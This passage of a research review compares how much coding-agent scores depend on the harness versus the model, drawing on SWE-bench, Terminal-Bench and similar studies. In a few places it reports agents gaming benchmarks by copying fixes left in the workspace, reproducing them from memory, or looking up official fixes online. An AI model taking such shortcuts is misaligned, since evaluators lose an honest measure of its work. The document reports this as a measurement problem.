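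The form of the tools now seems to have little effect on what a capable model can solve compared with the results for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, as long as the model knows how to use them. Their form can still change the cost and, to a lesser extent, how reliably the model repeats a success.

### Planning

A model can plan within its ordinary text output, but Fan and colleagues tested a more formal version, a to-do list that the harness stores outside the conversation. The harness instructs the model to break any task of about three or more steps into a list before doing anything else. It then shows the model the current list before each step, and the model marks one item as in progress and ticks off finished items. Old versions of the list don't accumulate in the conversation history.

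For the smallest Nemotron model, the list nearly doubled the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, from 13.6% to 25.2%. The median run grew from five turns to 40, and the share of runs that ended before the model had edited anything fell from 68.6% to 27.8%. The cost per task rose from about two cents to nine because the model was doing more work.

The two strongest models took fewer turns on the same tasks when they had a list. The median run fell from 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, and their costs dropped by about 30%. Most of the skipped turns were checks after the edit. Pass rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The models therefore saved turns and money with little loss in pass rate on this benchmark, although some of the skipped checks might matter in a project without good tests.

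The list did not clearly help the middle-sized model. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved slightly fewer tasks with the list, cost more to run, and ended more runs without making an edit.

How much a plan helps also depends on which model writes it. In *DCAS* (2026), Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code without a planning step and 48.2% when it wrote its own plan first. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan, Qwen3-Coder solved 57.8%. The planning step added 5.4 points, and the stronger model's understanding of the problem added another 9.6. A product that divides work between models in this way might appear to have a better harness even though much of its gain comes from a better model.

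There is less evidence that planning instructions raise scores for stronger closed models. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) compares prompts that ask for a plan first with prompts that ask only for a solution, on OpenAI models from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.5, and reports mixed results.

### Do the strongest models still benefit?

The results so far suggest that most parts of a harness raise pass rates when the model is weak or the context window is small, and otherwise mainly affect cost. Planning fits this pattern fairly well, but typed tools fit it less well because of the Mistral results.

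Context management helps more when the context window is small, and it helps strong models more than weak ones. In Fan and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified with a 32k window, it added 45 to 54 points for the two strongest models and only 11 to 14 for the weakest. A strong model that runs out of room loses many tasks it would have solved, while a weak one would have failed most of them anyway. Even with a 128k window, the full strategy added a statistically significant six points for the largest Nemotron model.

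*CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested the strongest closed models, which Fan and colleagues and Lewis did not, although it used a different form of context management. It gave each of seven models two tools and a paragraph of guidance, and let the model decide when to shorten its own history. One tool replaces finished work with a summary the model writes, and the other replaces individual tool outputs with one-line notes. The study compared this setup with the same harness without the tools, and both versions had a context window of one million tokens.

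With a summary tool, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cut the cost of a session by 16% to 58%. Their scores fell by a few percent on sessions of mixed exercises and rose on sessions with harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra cut its costs by about half on the mixed sessions, but it passed 71 of 80 scientific programming steps, compared with 76 when it kept everything. Claude Fable 5.1 saved almost nothing on the mixed sessions at list prices, and its score fell by 11% on the harder ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 never used the tool. Each model ran only three sessions of each kind, so the differences in score are uncertain, but cost clearly changed more than accuracy did.

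These results are consistent with the pattern, but they don't test its most important part. On the mixed sessions, the histories that the models left alone grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens, far below the one-million-token limit, so context management had no overflow to prevent. In *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests translation of advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, every successful run by the best models, GPT-6 Astra, Fable and Opus 4.8, also finished within its first context window.

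On longer jobs, the gain for a strong model would probably be large again if researchers compared a tool that manages its history with one that simply stops when the context window fills. The longest session that Busch and colleagues built has 212 turns and produces about 1.5 million tokens of raw history, more than even their largest window can hold. Some part of the tool has to shorten a history that long, however capable the model is.

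## How much do scores move when only the harness changes?

The experiments on context management, tools and planning changed one part of a harness at a time, but someone choosing a coding tool has to compare whole products, which differ in many ways. A harness swap compares whole harnesses directly by running the same model on the same tasks in each. Some published swaps show gaps of more than 20 points, which did much to popularize the idea that the product now matters more than the model.

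### The large gaps

The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists many agents that run the same model. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, picked out nine that ran Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, had the lowest pass rate at 58.0%, and ForgeCode, a third-party tool, had the highest at 79.8%. Terminus 2, the benchmark's deliberately plain agent, reached 62.9%. GPT-5, by contrast, did better in its maker's product. Guo and colleagues found that it scored 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent.

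*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) also cites two academic benchmarks. Scores spanned 23.8 points across six harnesses in Harness-Bench and 27.4 points across five in Claw-SWE-Bench. Both figures come from the first versions of the benchmark papers, and both teams have since published revised results with seven harnesses.

The revised version of *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models once each on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, and gave partial credit for each finished part. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on fixing 350 real bugs in several programming languages and averaged three runs for each pairing of model and harness.

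The most quoted commercial example comes from Endor Labs, a software security company. It tests agents on open-source code with known security flaws and gives separate scores for whether the result works and whether it is secure. In April, *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 produced working code on 87.2% of tasks in Cursor and 61.5% in Codex. In June, *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) corrected these figures to 84.9% and 62.6% because some agents had copied a fix left in the workspace or reproduced one from memory. Tunguz still used the April figures seven weeks later.

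Each of these three projects tested several models, and the gap between harnesses depended heavily on the model:

| Results | Largest gap for one model | Smallest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 39.2 points (Qwen3.8-27B) | 5.0 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 24.3 points (Qwen 3.6-flash) | 10.2 points (GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) |
| Compagna | 22.3 points (GPT-5.5) | 1.1 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

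Often one or two harnesses account for most of a large gap in a model's scores. Qwen3.8-27B scored between 58.3 and 65.1 in five of Yao and colleagues' harnesses, but only 34.3 in Nanobot and 25.9 in Goose. In a sample of its Goose runs, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, almost all to a tool for reading files. Other models read the files through the command line. The smallest Nemotron model failed in much the same way when its harness no longer included the tools it had been trained to use.

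Stronger models' scores varied less across harnesses. Across Yao and colleagues' ten models, the correlation between a model's average score and the spread of its scores was −0.76. Those scores include partial credit, however. The share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in full still ranged from 23.0% to 32.1% depending on the harness.

GenericAgent, a harness designed to use few tokens, scored lowest with all three models Zheng and colleagues tested. Without it and a variant derived from it, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. Hermes Agent came first with every model, each time 1.9 points ahead of OpenClaw. With three runs per score, this is some evidence that one harness can be slightly better for several models.

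### Why some gaps come out too large

A model's output is partly random, so its score changes from run to run. Liu and Han cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who repeated unchanged setups ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points.

The gap that chance produces between the best and worst harnesses grows with the number compared. Suppose that several equally good harnesses each run once, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The expected gap between the best and worst is about 1.7 points with two harnesses and about 4.5 with nine. Chance therefore can't explain the 21.8-point gap between the Terminal-Bench entries, but it could explain many of the two- or three-point gains that tool makers advertise.

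The way a harness is connected to a benchmark can affect scores far more than chance does. Zheng and colleagues tested GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, with two setups. In the first, the model had to write its change as a patch, a text that lists the lines to remove and add. The benchmark couldn't apply 69.1% of these patches, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. In the second, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark detected the changes. The pass rate rose from 19.3% to 71.2% with the same model and harness. (The first version of the paper reported 19.1% and 73.4%.) A researcher who connected one harness well and another badly could mistake the resulting gap in scores for a difference in quality between the harnesses.

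Time limits can have a similar effect. In *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor*, Compagna (2026) reported that Sonnet 5 produced working code on 63.1% of tasks in Cursor and 83.2% in Claude Code, reversing the order Endor had found with Fable 5 and three versions of Opus. The model responded at about the same speed in both tools, but it needed a median of 46 turns per task in Cursor and 32 in Claude Code. On the first attempt, 65 of 200 Cursor runs hit the time limit, compared with 20 in Claude Code, and 32 of those 65 left no changes. Needing more turns is a disadvantage, but the size of the gap depends partly on the time limit Endor set. Compagna concludes that harness rankings are "not durable".

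Leaked answers are another problem, since a model may be able to reach them more easily in some harnesses than in others. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their test environments still contained the project's later history, including the official fix. When they removed that history, the pass rate of Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw fell by 8.0 points and that of Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Endor's corrections similarly narrowed Opus 4.8's advantage in Cursor over Claude Code from 4.2 points to 1.7.

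Many published comparisons also come from companies with a product to promote. Tool makers who submit to a public leaderboard can tune their harness to its tasks. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of such tuning with an automated method that rewrote GenericAgent based on its results on the same tasks later used to score it. The pass rate rose by 2.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the model, but the researchers warn against treating this as a fair win over the other harnesses. Gorinova and colleagues note that the amount of reasoning a tool requests from the model can also change the result, even when the model's name stays the same.

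None of this fully explains the GPT-5.5 gap. Plate examined 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex and that some other combination solved. GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of them in Codex, which Plate took as a sign of a systematic limitation in the harness. But with around 200 tasks in total, a 26-point gap would be about 50 tasks, so these 30 leave part of it unexplained. Some of the failures also look like ordinary model mistakes. In one, GPT-5.5 called a Python function with an argument it doesn't accept, on a task that every other combination solved. A rerun could have shown whether Codex made this kind of error more likely. By September, Codex was near the top of Endor's ranking with a newer model. GPT-6 Astra in Codex was just behind Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, which led with 87.2% working code (Haynes, 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*).

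### Reruns as the yardstick

Liu and Han asked whether switching harnesses changes a score more than rerunning the same harness does. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens its history. They reran five of the models in all three harnesses and the other two in at least one.

The agents could reach the model but not the internet. In earlier runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the official fix in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those results.

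The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified each pairing of model and harness solved. Reviewers had estimated that each of these would take a person at least an hour, and the other 447 tasks were classed as easier. Where there are several numbers, each is from a separate run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
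| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Each harness did best with some models. Averaged over all seven models, Claude Code was 0.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 ahead of OpenCode, but neither difference was statistically significant. A gap in one run can also disappear in the next. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but each of the three harnesses solved 24 in the second.

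Pass rates can hide changes in individual tasks, so Liu and Han also counted flips, meaning tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. If *b* tasks pass only in the first run and *c* only in the second, out of *n* tasks, then

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

difference in pass rate = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Of 391 easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 11 only in Claude Code and three only in mini-SWE-agent. The flip rate was 3.6% (14/391), and the pass rate was 2.0 points higher in Claude Code (8/391). If each flip were equally likely to favor either harness, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Correcting for three comparisons raises that to 17%, so the difference could easily be chance.

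On the hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for both reruns and harness swaps, compared with 26% for model swaps. Two runs on the same task also overlapped in the files they changed about as much after a harness swap as after a rerun, but less after a model swap.

The 26% depends on which models Liu and Han chose, since the weakest solved about 11 of the hard tasks and the strongest about 37. Swapping two equally good models would probably change fewer outcomes. The flip rate is also a poor way to detect a small, steady advantage. A harness that reliably solved three extra tasks in every 100 would raise the flip rate from 13% to 16% at most, which would be hard to notice with so few tasks.

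Liu and Han used the easier tasks, which four of the models attempted, to estimate how large an undetected difference could be. They compared three pairs of harnesses on each model, which gave 12 differences. In eight of these, the 90% interval stayed within 5 points in either direction, so a larger difference is unlikely. The average difference between Claude Code, a full commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, was 0.2 points across the four models. The interval ran from −0.9 to 1.2, so any average difference is probably below 2 points.

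A difference within the 5-point bound could still matter to a company. Liu and Han estimate that a single comparison on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points. On the 45 hard tasks, a comparison would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

Running each harness only once can give misleading results, even with 445 tasks. On the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second run, it scored 3.4 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, a statistically significant difference for that run alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant. The model also showed no clear difference between the harnesses on spreadsheet editing or data analysis.

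The results for Claude Opus 5.5 come closest to testing the strongest commercial models. On the 391 easier tasks that it completed in every harness, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode, so any advantage for Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, was small. But 358 of the tasks passed in all three harnesses and 15 in none, so results differed on only 18. When a model solves nearly every task, a benchmark can hide differences between harnesses, as it can between models. On the hard tasks, where scores had more room to differ, Claude Code had no lead.

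Liu and Han also altered Claude Code while running Claude Opus 5 on the hard tasks. The normal version solved 35 or 36 of them. It solved 36 and 37 without its editing tools, and 34 without its command line. A year-old release also solved 34.

### When a harness suits one model and not another

Liu and Han report one combination of model and harness that lowered scores and another that raised them. The loss was on the easier tasks, where Qwen3.8-27B solved 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, but 70.1% in OpenCode. That gap of 8 to 9 points is much larger than reruns would normally produce.

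The likely cause is the output cap, the limit on how much text a model may write in one response. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reasoned for so long that it reached the cap before requesting any action. When this happened, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode ended the run. OpenCode ended 34 runs this way; 33 of those runs failed, and 32 left the project's files unchanged.

Follow-up tests only partly confirmed this explanation. Liu and Han selected 73 tasks on which an OpenCode run had ended at the cap and ran each twice with the normal cap and twice with one four times as large. The larger cap raised successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, an increase that fell just short of statistical significance. They also gave OpenCode the instruction to continue that Claude Code uses and tested it on 41 failed tasks. The success rate was 63% with the instruction and 59% without it. OpenCode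 had failed all 41 tasks the first time but passed more than half of its attempts when rerun with nothing changed, so reaching the cap is partly a matter of chance.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode had the best results. It solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. That is a lead of 14 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 23. This result is less certain than the Qwen one, because Liu and Han don't explain what caused it and it was the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, so it probably overstates the true advantage. On the easier tasks, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

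These results make a general ranking of harnesses nearly useless to a buyer. A buyer who tested harnesses only with Qwen3.8-27B would reject OpenCode, but might choose it after testing only with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Commercial tools against plain loops

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made a similar comparison in February 2026. It normally tests models in two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model generates advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Readers had asked whether METR was underestimating models by not using the products the models' makers had put so much effort into.

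METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in the ReAct and Claude Code harnesses, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To estimate the uncertainty, it recalculated the results many times on randomly redrawn data, called bootstrap samples. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

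Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR acknowledges that its connection to Claude Code and Codex was somewhat rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in Codex. The comparison is evidence against the idea that elaborate commercial harnesses give strong models a large advantage on long tasks done without human help. It doesn't show that the harnesses are equal, because METR published no bound on how large the difference could be.

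### Much larger gaps on the same hard tasks

Results from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory point the other way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, used the same 45 hard tasks as Liu and Han, with four attempts at each. Their harnesses were OpenCode, Codex and two others called Pi and DeepAgents. These are the average pass rates:

| Model | OpenCode | Pi | DeepAgents | Codex |
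|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 52.2% | 31.1% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.9% | 42.2% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2% | 35.6% | 31.1% | 36.1% |

Differences of 32 and 38 points are far too large to be chance. The tasks and scoring don't seem to explain the disagreement with Liu and Han, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode scored about the same in both studies, 22% here and 24% in theirs. Most of the large gaps involve Codex and DeepAgents, which Liu and Han didn't test. Codex can do these tasks with a suitable model, since it solved 65.6% of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it fell far behind OpenCode with two models from other companies, and finished only slightly ahead of the other harnesses with the remaining two.

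Liu and Han's bounds therefore apply only to the harnesses and models they tested. OpenCode's results suggest that one harness can work with many models, but a model can still lose half its score or more in a harness that doesn't suit it. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview's score stayed within 5 points across all four harnesses, so performance in an unfamiliar harness seems to depend partly on the model.

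Codex's results also depended on the kind of task. It was the worst harness for MiniMax M3 on bug fixes, but on LOCA-Bench, which tests long plans that involve a lot of information, the model scored 87.0% in Codex and no more than 24.0% in any other harness.

Zhang and colleagues separate solving the task from finishing the run properly, two things that a pass rate combines. They call a run a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves a result the benchmark can score, whether or not the result is correct. In the Django example, an agent that fixed one validator, overlooked the other and announced that it was done would have a valid completion but fail the task. An agent that fixed both and then crashed might pass the task without a valid completion.

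They also calculate how far each pairing departs from what its two parts would predict:

pairing effect = rate for this pair − model's average − harness's average + overall average

On the hard bug fixes, Kimi K2.7's rate of valid completions was 17.6 points below what this calculation predicts in Codex and 16.6 points above it in Pi. This suggests that at least part of Kimi's trouble in Codex was finishing a run at all.

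A model can finish every run properly in a harness and still score poorly. On ClawMark, which simulates several days of office work, all of Kimi's runs in Codex finished properly, but the average score was only 12 out of 100. In OpenCode, 88% of runs finished properly and the average score was 70. In DeepAgents, only 53% did, but the average score was 59.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause in the records and found that in 40.5% of the Pi runs and 6.75% of the Codex runs, Kimi reasoned about its next step and then produced neither an action nor a message. This can't be the main explanation, because those runs scored almost as well as the others in the same harness. They did not identify what else made Kimi stop early or work badly in both harnesses.

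### What happens when a person is present

In nearly all of these tests, an agent gets a task and works alone until it stops. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its test runs by offering to do more, such as saving the changes to the project's history. Such an offer might be helpful in ordinary use, but in the tests there was nobody to reply.

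Much of the engineering in a commercial harness is for the user, such as showing changes clearly, asking permission before a risky command, and letting the user interrupt or undo a step. Automated benchmarks don't score any of this. They may even count a run as a failure if the tool asks a sensible question about an ambiguous request. So when a benchmark comparison changes only the harness, a good product could look no better than a plain loop.

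Some harness differences could also be smaller when a person is using the tool. When OpenCode stopped at the output cap without changing any files, a user would probably have noticed and typed "continue". A Cursor user might have let Sonnet 5 run past Endor's time limit. Tasks counted as failures in the benchmark would then be delays or annoyances, which could still influence which tool people choose.

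VitaBench is the one benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' suite with a simulated user. A second model plays a customer and reveals its requirements over several turns. The gaps between harnesses ranged from 4 points for Kimi K2.7 to 11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview. But the tasks involve using online services, not programming, and the researchers switched off the harnesses' own tools, so the test only loosely resembles a programmer working with an agent.

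The tasks also leave out much of developers' work. Gorinova and colleagues note that benchmark problems come from clearly written reports with cleanly finished solutions, while developers also ask agents to design interfaces or choose between ways of organizing the code. Hidden tests can't measure whether a change fits the rest of the project. Liu and Han's agents also started every task with fresh settings and no web access, so a harness couldn't score higher by searching online documentation or remembering a project between sessions. Those features might make a larger difference in daily use, but testing this would require the same model, real projects and enough repeated sessions to separate the harness's effect from chance.

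## How much of the difference between agents comes from the model?

A harness swap keeps the model fixed, so it can't show whether changing the model would have mattered more. Comparing the two requires scores from several models in several harnesses. In this invented example, two models each run in two harnesses:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 64% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 40% |

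Model 1 averages 67% and Model 2 averages 45%, a difference of 22 points. Harness A averages 60% and Harness B 52%, a difference of 8 points. If the two effects added up, Harness A would lead by 8 points with each model. It leads by 6 with Model 1 and by 10 with Model 2, so every score differs from the sum by a pairing effect of one point.

Suppose a leaderboard lists only Model 1 in Harness A and Model 2 in Harness B, and their scores differ by 30 points. There is no way to calculate from these scores how much of the gap the model caused. Public leaderboards often look like this because many teams submit their own harness with a single model. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, counted 111 models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, 93 of which appear in only one harness. Of the 65 harnesses, 39 appear with only one model.

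### A formula for the split

Bulut uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the agents are the students and the tasks are the questions. He applied it to 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with this formula:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *μ*<sub>m</sub> + *γ*<sub>s</sub> + *δ*<sub>a</sub> − **x**<sub>j</sub>·**β** − *ε*<sub>j</sub>

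- *P* is the probability that run *a* solves task *j*.
- *β*<sub>0</sub> is a constant that sets the overall level.
- *μ*<sub>m</sub> is the effect of *m*, the model used in the run.
- *γ*<sub>s</sub> is the effect of *s*, the harness.
- *δ*<sub>a</sub> is the part of the run's ability that the model and harness effects don't explain.
- **x**<sub>j</sub> lists known features of the task, such as the project it comes from, and **β** holds the amount that each feature adds to the difficulty. The Terminal-Bench analysis leaves this term out.
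- *ε*<sub>j</sub> is the rest of the task's difficulty.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. Zero logits means a 50% chance of success, one means 73% and two means 88%. The same improvement in ability therefore adds more percentage points to the success rate on a task of medium difficulty than on one the agent nearly always solves.

Bulut assumes that the model effects follow a bell curve around zero, and likewise the harness and pairing effects. The data determine how wide each curve is, expressed as a variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>. The model's share is then

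*σ*<sub>μ</sub><sup>2</sup> / (*σ*<sub>μ</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>γ</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>δ</sub><sup>2</sup>)

and the other two shares have the same denominator. A model share of 88% doesn't mean that the model does 88% of the work in any agent. It means that the differences in ability between the agents on the leaderboard come mostly from differences between their models.

If each pairing has only one run, *δ* includes the pairing effect, chance, and any differences the labels hide, such as a newer version of the harness or more attempts. Separating chance from the pairing effect requires repeated runs of the same pairing. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, treats the variation between repeated runs as a fourth component.

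### Results from two leaderboards

These are Bulut's estimates, with the uncertainty interval in brackets where he gives one:

| Runs | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |

The 38% harness share on SWE-bench Verified is unreliable. When a harness appears only once, with a model that appears nowhere else, their effects can't be separated using the data, so the estimated split depends mostly on the assumed bell curves. Bulut therefore removed every run whose model had only one harness or whose harness had only one model, and repeated this until no such runs remained. That left 35 runs, with ten models and ten harnesses. The harness share fell to 14%, but with so few runs it could plausibly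 be as low as 2% or as high as 39%. The harness effect in this group was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Terminal-Bench provides better evidence. More than half of its 55 models appear in at least two harnesses, most runs made five attempts at each task, and 33 runs used the plain Terminus 2 harness. The result also held when Bulut changed how he cleaned the data. With only the 98 crossed runs, the shares were 91%, 5% and 4%.

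Bulut also tested whether the formula could predict the scores of runs not used to fit it. For the 102 Terminal-Bench runs whose model and harness both appeared in other runs, its predictions were off by an average of 4.1 points. Predicting each score from the average of the same model's other runs gave an error of 4.9 points. For 36 comparable runs on SWE-bench Verified, the formula was off by 7.4 points and the model average by 7.2. So once the model was known, knowing the harness improved the prediction very little.

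The pairing effect is small on average but can be large for a particular combination. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored 26% with the same agent but 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. Bad data can also easily distort an estimate of the pairing effect. Bulut discarded two SWE-bench runs whose result files did not match their reported scores. Keeping them would have made the pairing variance more than five times as large.

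None of these estimates establishes cause and effect, because the teams chose their own models and harnesses. A skilled team might choose a strong model and also build a good harness, and the formula can only partly separate their effects.

### What the shares mean on one task

On Terminal-Bench, the variance is 2.40 for models, 0.22 for harnesses and 0.10 for pairings. Taking square roots gives the standard deviations, or typical distances from the average, which are 1.55 logits for models, 0.47 for harnesses and 0.32 for pairings.

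Take a task that an average model in an average harness solves half the time, so that its log odds are zero. Replacing the model with one that is a standard deviation better raises the log odds to 1.55. The chance of success becomes

1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.55</sup>) = 82.5%

With an average model and a harness one standard deviation better than average, the log odds are 0.47 and the chance of success is 61.5%. A pairing one standard deviation better than expected gives about 58%. The better model adds about 32 percentage points and the better harness about 11. This imbalance is much smaller than their 88% and 8% shares of the variance suggest, because variance squares differences and so exaggerates the larger effect.

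If two rivals rent the same model, *μ* is identical for both and cancels out. The difference in their ability is then

(*γ*<sub>A</sub> + *δ*<sub>A</sub>) − (*γ*<sub>B</sub> + *δ*<sub>B</sub>)

Bulut's variances imply that two harnesses picked at random to run the same model would differ by an average of 0.64 logits. On a task of medium difficulty, that is roughly the difference between a 58% and a 42% chance of success. For two models picked at random to run in the same harness, the difference would be roughly 71% to 29%.

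The 16-point gap probably overstates the difference between good commercial tools, because the leaderboard includes weak harnesses as well as strong ones, and *δ* includes differences in version and luck. Liu and Han found much smaller average gaps among Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

### Similar results on other benchmarks

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared models and harnesses across 54 benchmarks and 6,627 tasks, not all of which involved programming. Eight models each ran in both Terminus 2 and their maker's own harness, with three attempts per task. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451, which is 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

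Two features of the study's design affect that ratio. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano, which is small and cheap, to Claude Opus 4.6, and this wide range increases the gap between models. The study also didn't test every harness with every model. Codex ran only GPT models, for example, so the study can't separate the quality of Codex from how well it suits GPT.

Shi and colleagues then used their results to build Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks, and tested newer models on it. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of them in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus 2. That 8.5-point difference is larger than GPT-5.5's 7.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 when each model ran in its maker's harness. But the difference is only seven tasks, and part of it arises because Terminus 2 has no built-in tools for images or the web. For the six lower-scoring models, switching between Terminus 2 and Claude Code changed the score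 by at most 2.4 points.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of professional work that experts had previously done themselves, such as preparing financial filings or rebuilding a 3D model. With the same harness, the share of tasks completed in full ranged from 4.3% with Grok 4.3 to 21.1% with GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 points. With the same model, the share varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses for GPT-5.5 and by 7.2 points across three for Claude Opus 4.7.

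Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) compared harnesses on tasks closer to ordinary programming, using *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode) on all 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the harness 0.3%, and the pairing of the two 0.4%.

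These percentages are small because Dan and colleagues divide up the variance in the outcomes of individual attempts, while Bulut divides up the differences in ability between agents. The task explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, and 65% was unexplained variation between attempts. Of the small part that the model, harness and pairing explain together, the model accounts for 80%, the harness for 9% and the pairing for 11%, which is close to Bulut's split.

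Across these wide selections of models, the choice of model typically matters about two to five times as much as the choice of harness. When the variances are converted to standard deviations, the spread between models is 3.3 times the spread between harnesses on Terminal-Bench, 2.5 times on the crossed SWE-bench runs and 3.0 times in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The ranges in *Agents' Last Exam* give ratios of 2.3 and 3.4, and those across the 54 benchmarks give 5.2.

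### Why do some studies find that the harness matters as much or more?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, reached the opposite result. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination. The minimal harness never shortened the history and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked the agent's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. These are the pass rates:

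| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models. Dividing the variance of the nine scores into the same three parts as Bulut did gives 88% for the harness, 3% for the model and 9% for pairing and chance, which is nearly the reverse of his Terminal-Bench result.

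The choice of models and harnesses largely explains this reversal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked these three models because the models were close together on a public leaderboard, but designed the harnesses to differ widely. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable strength, and don't present 7.8 as a universal ratio. Their limit of 50 steps per run may also have favored the more efficient harnesses. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the two strongest models typically needed more than 50 turns on this benchmark.

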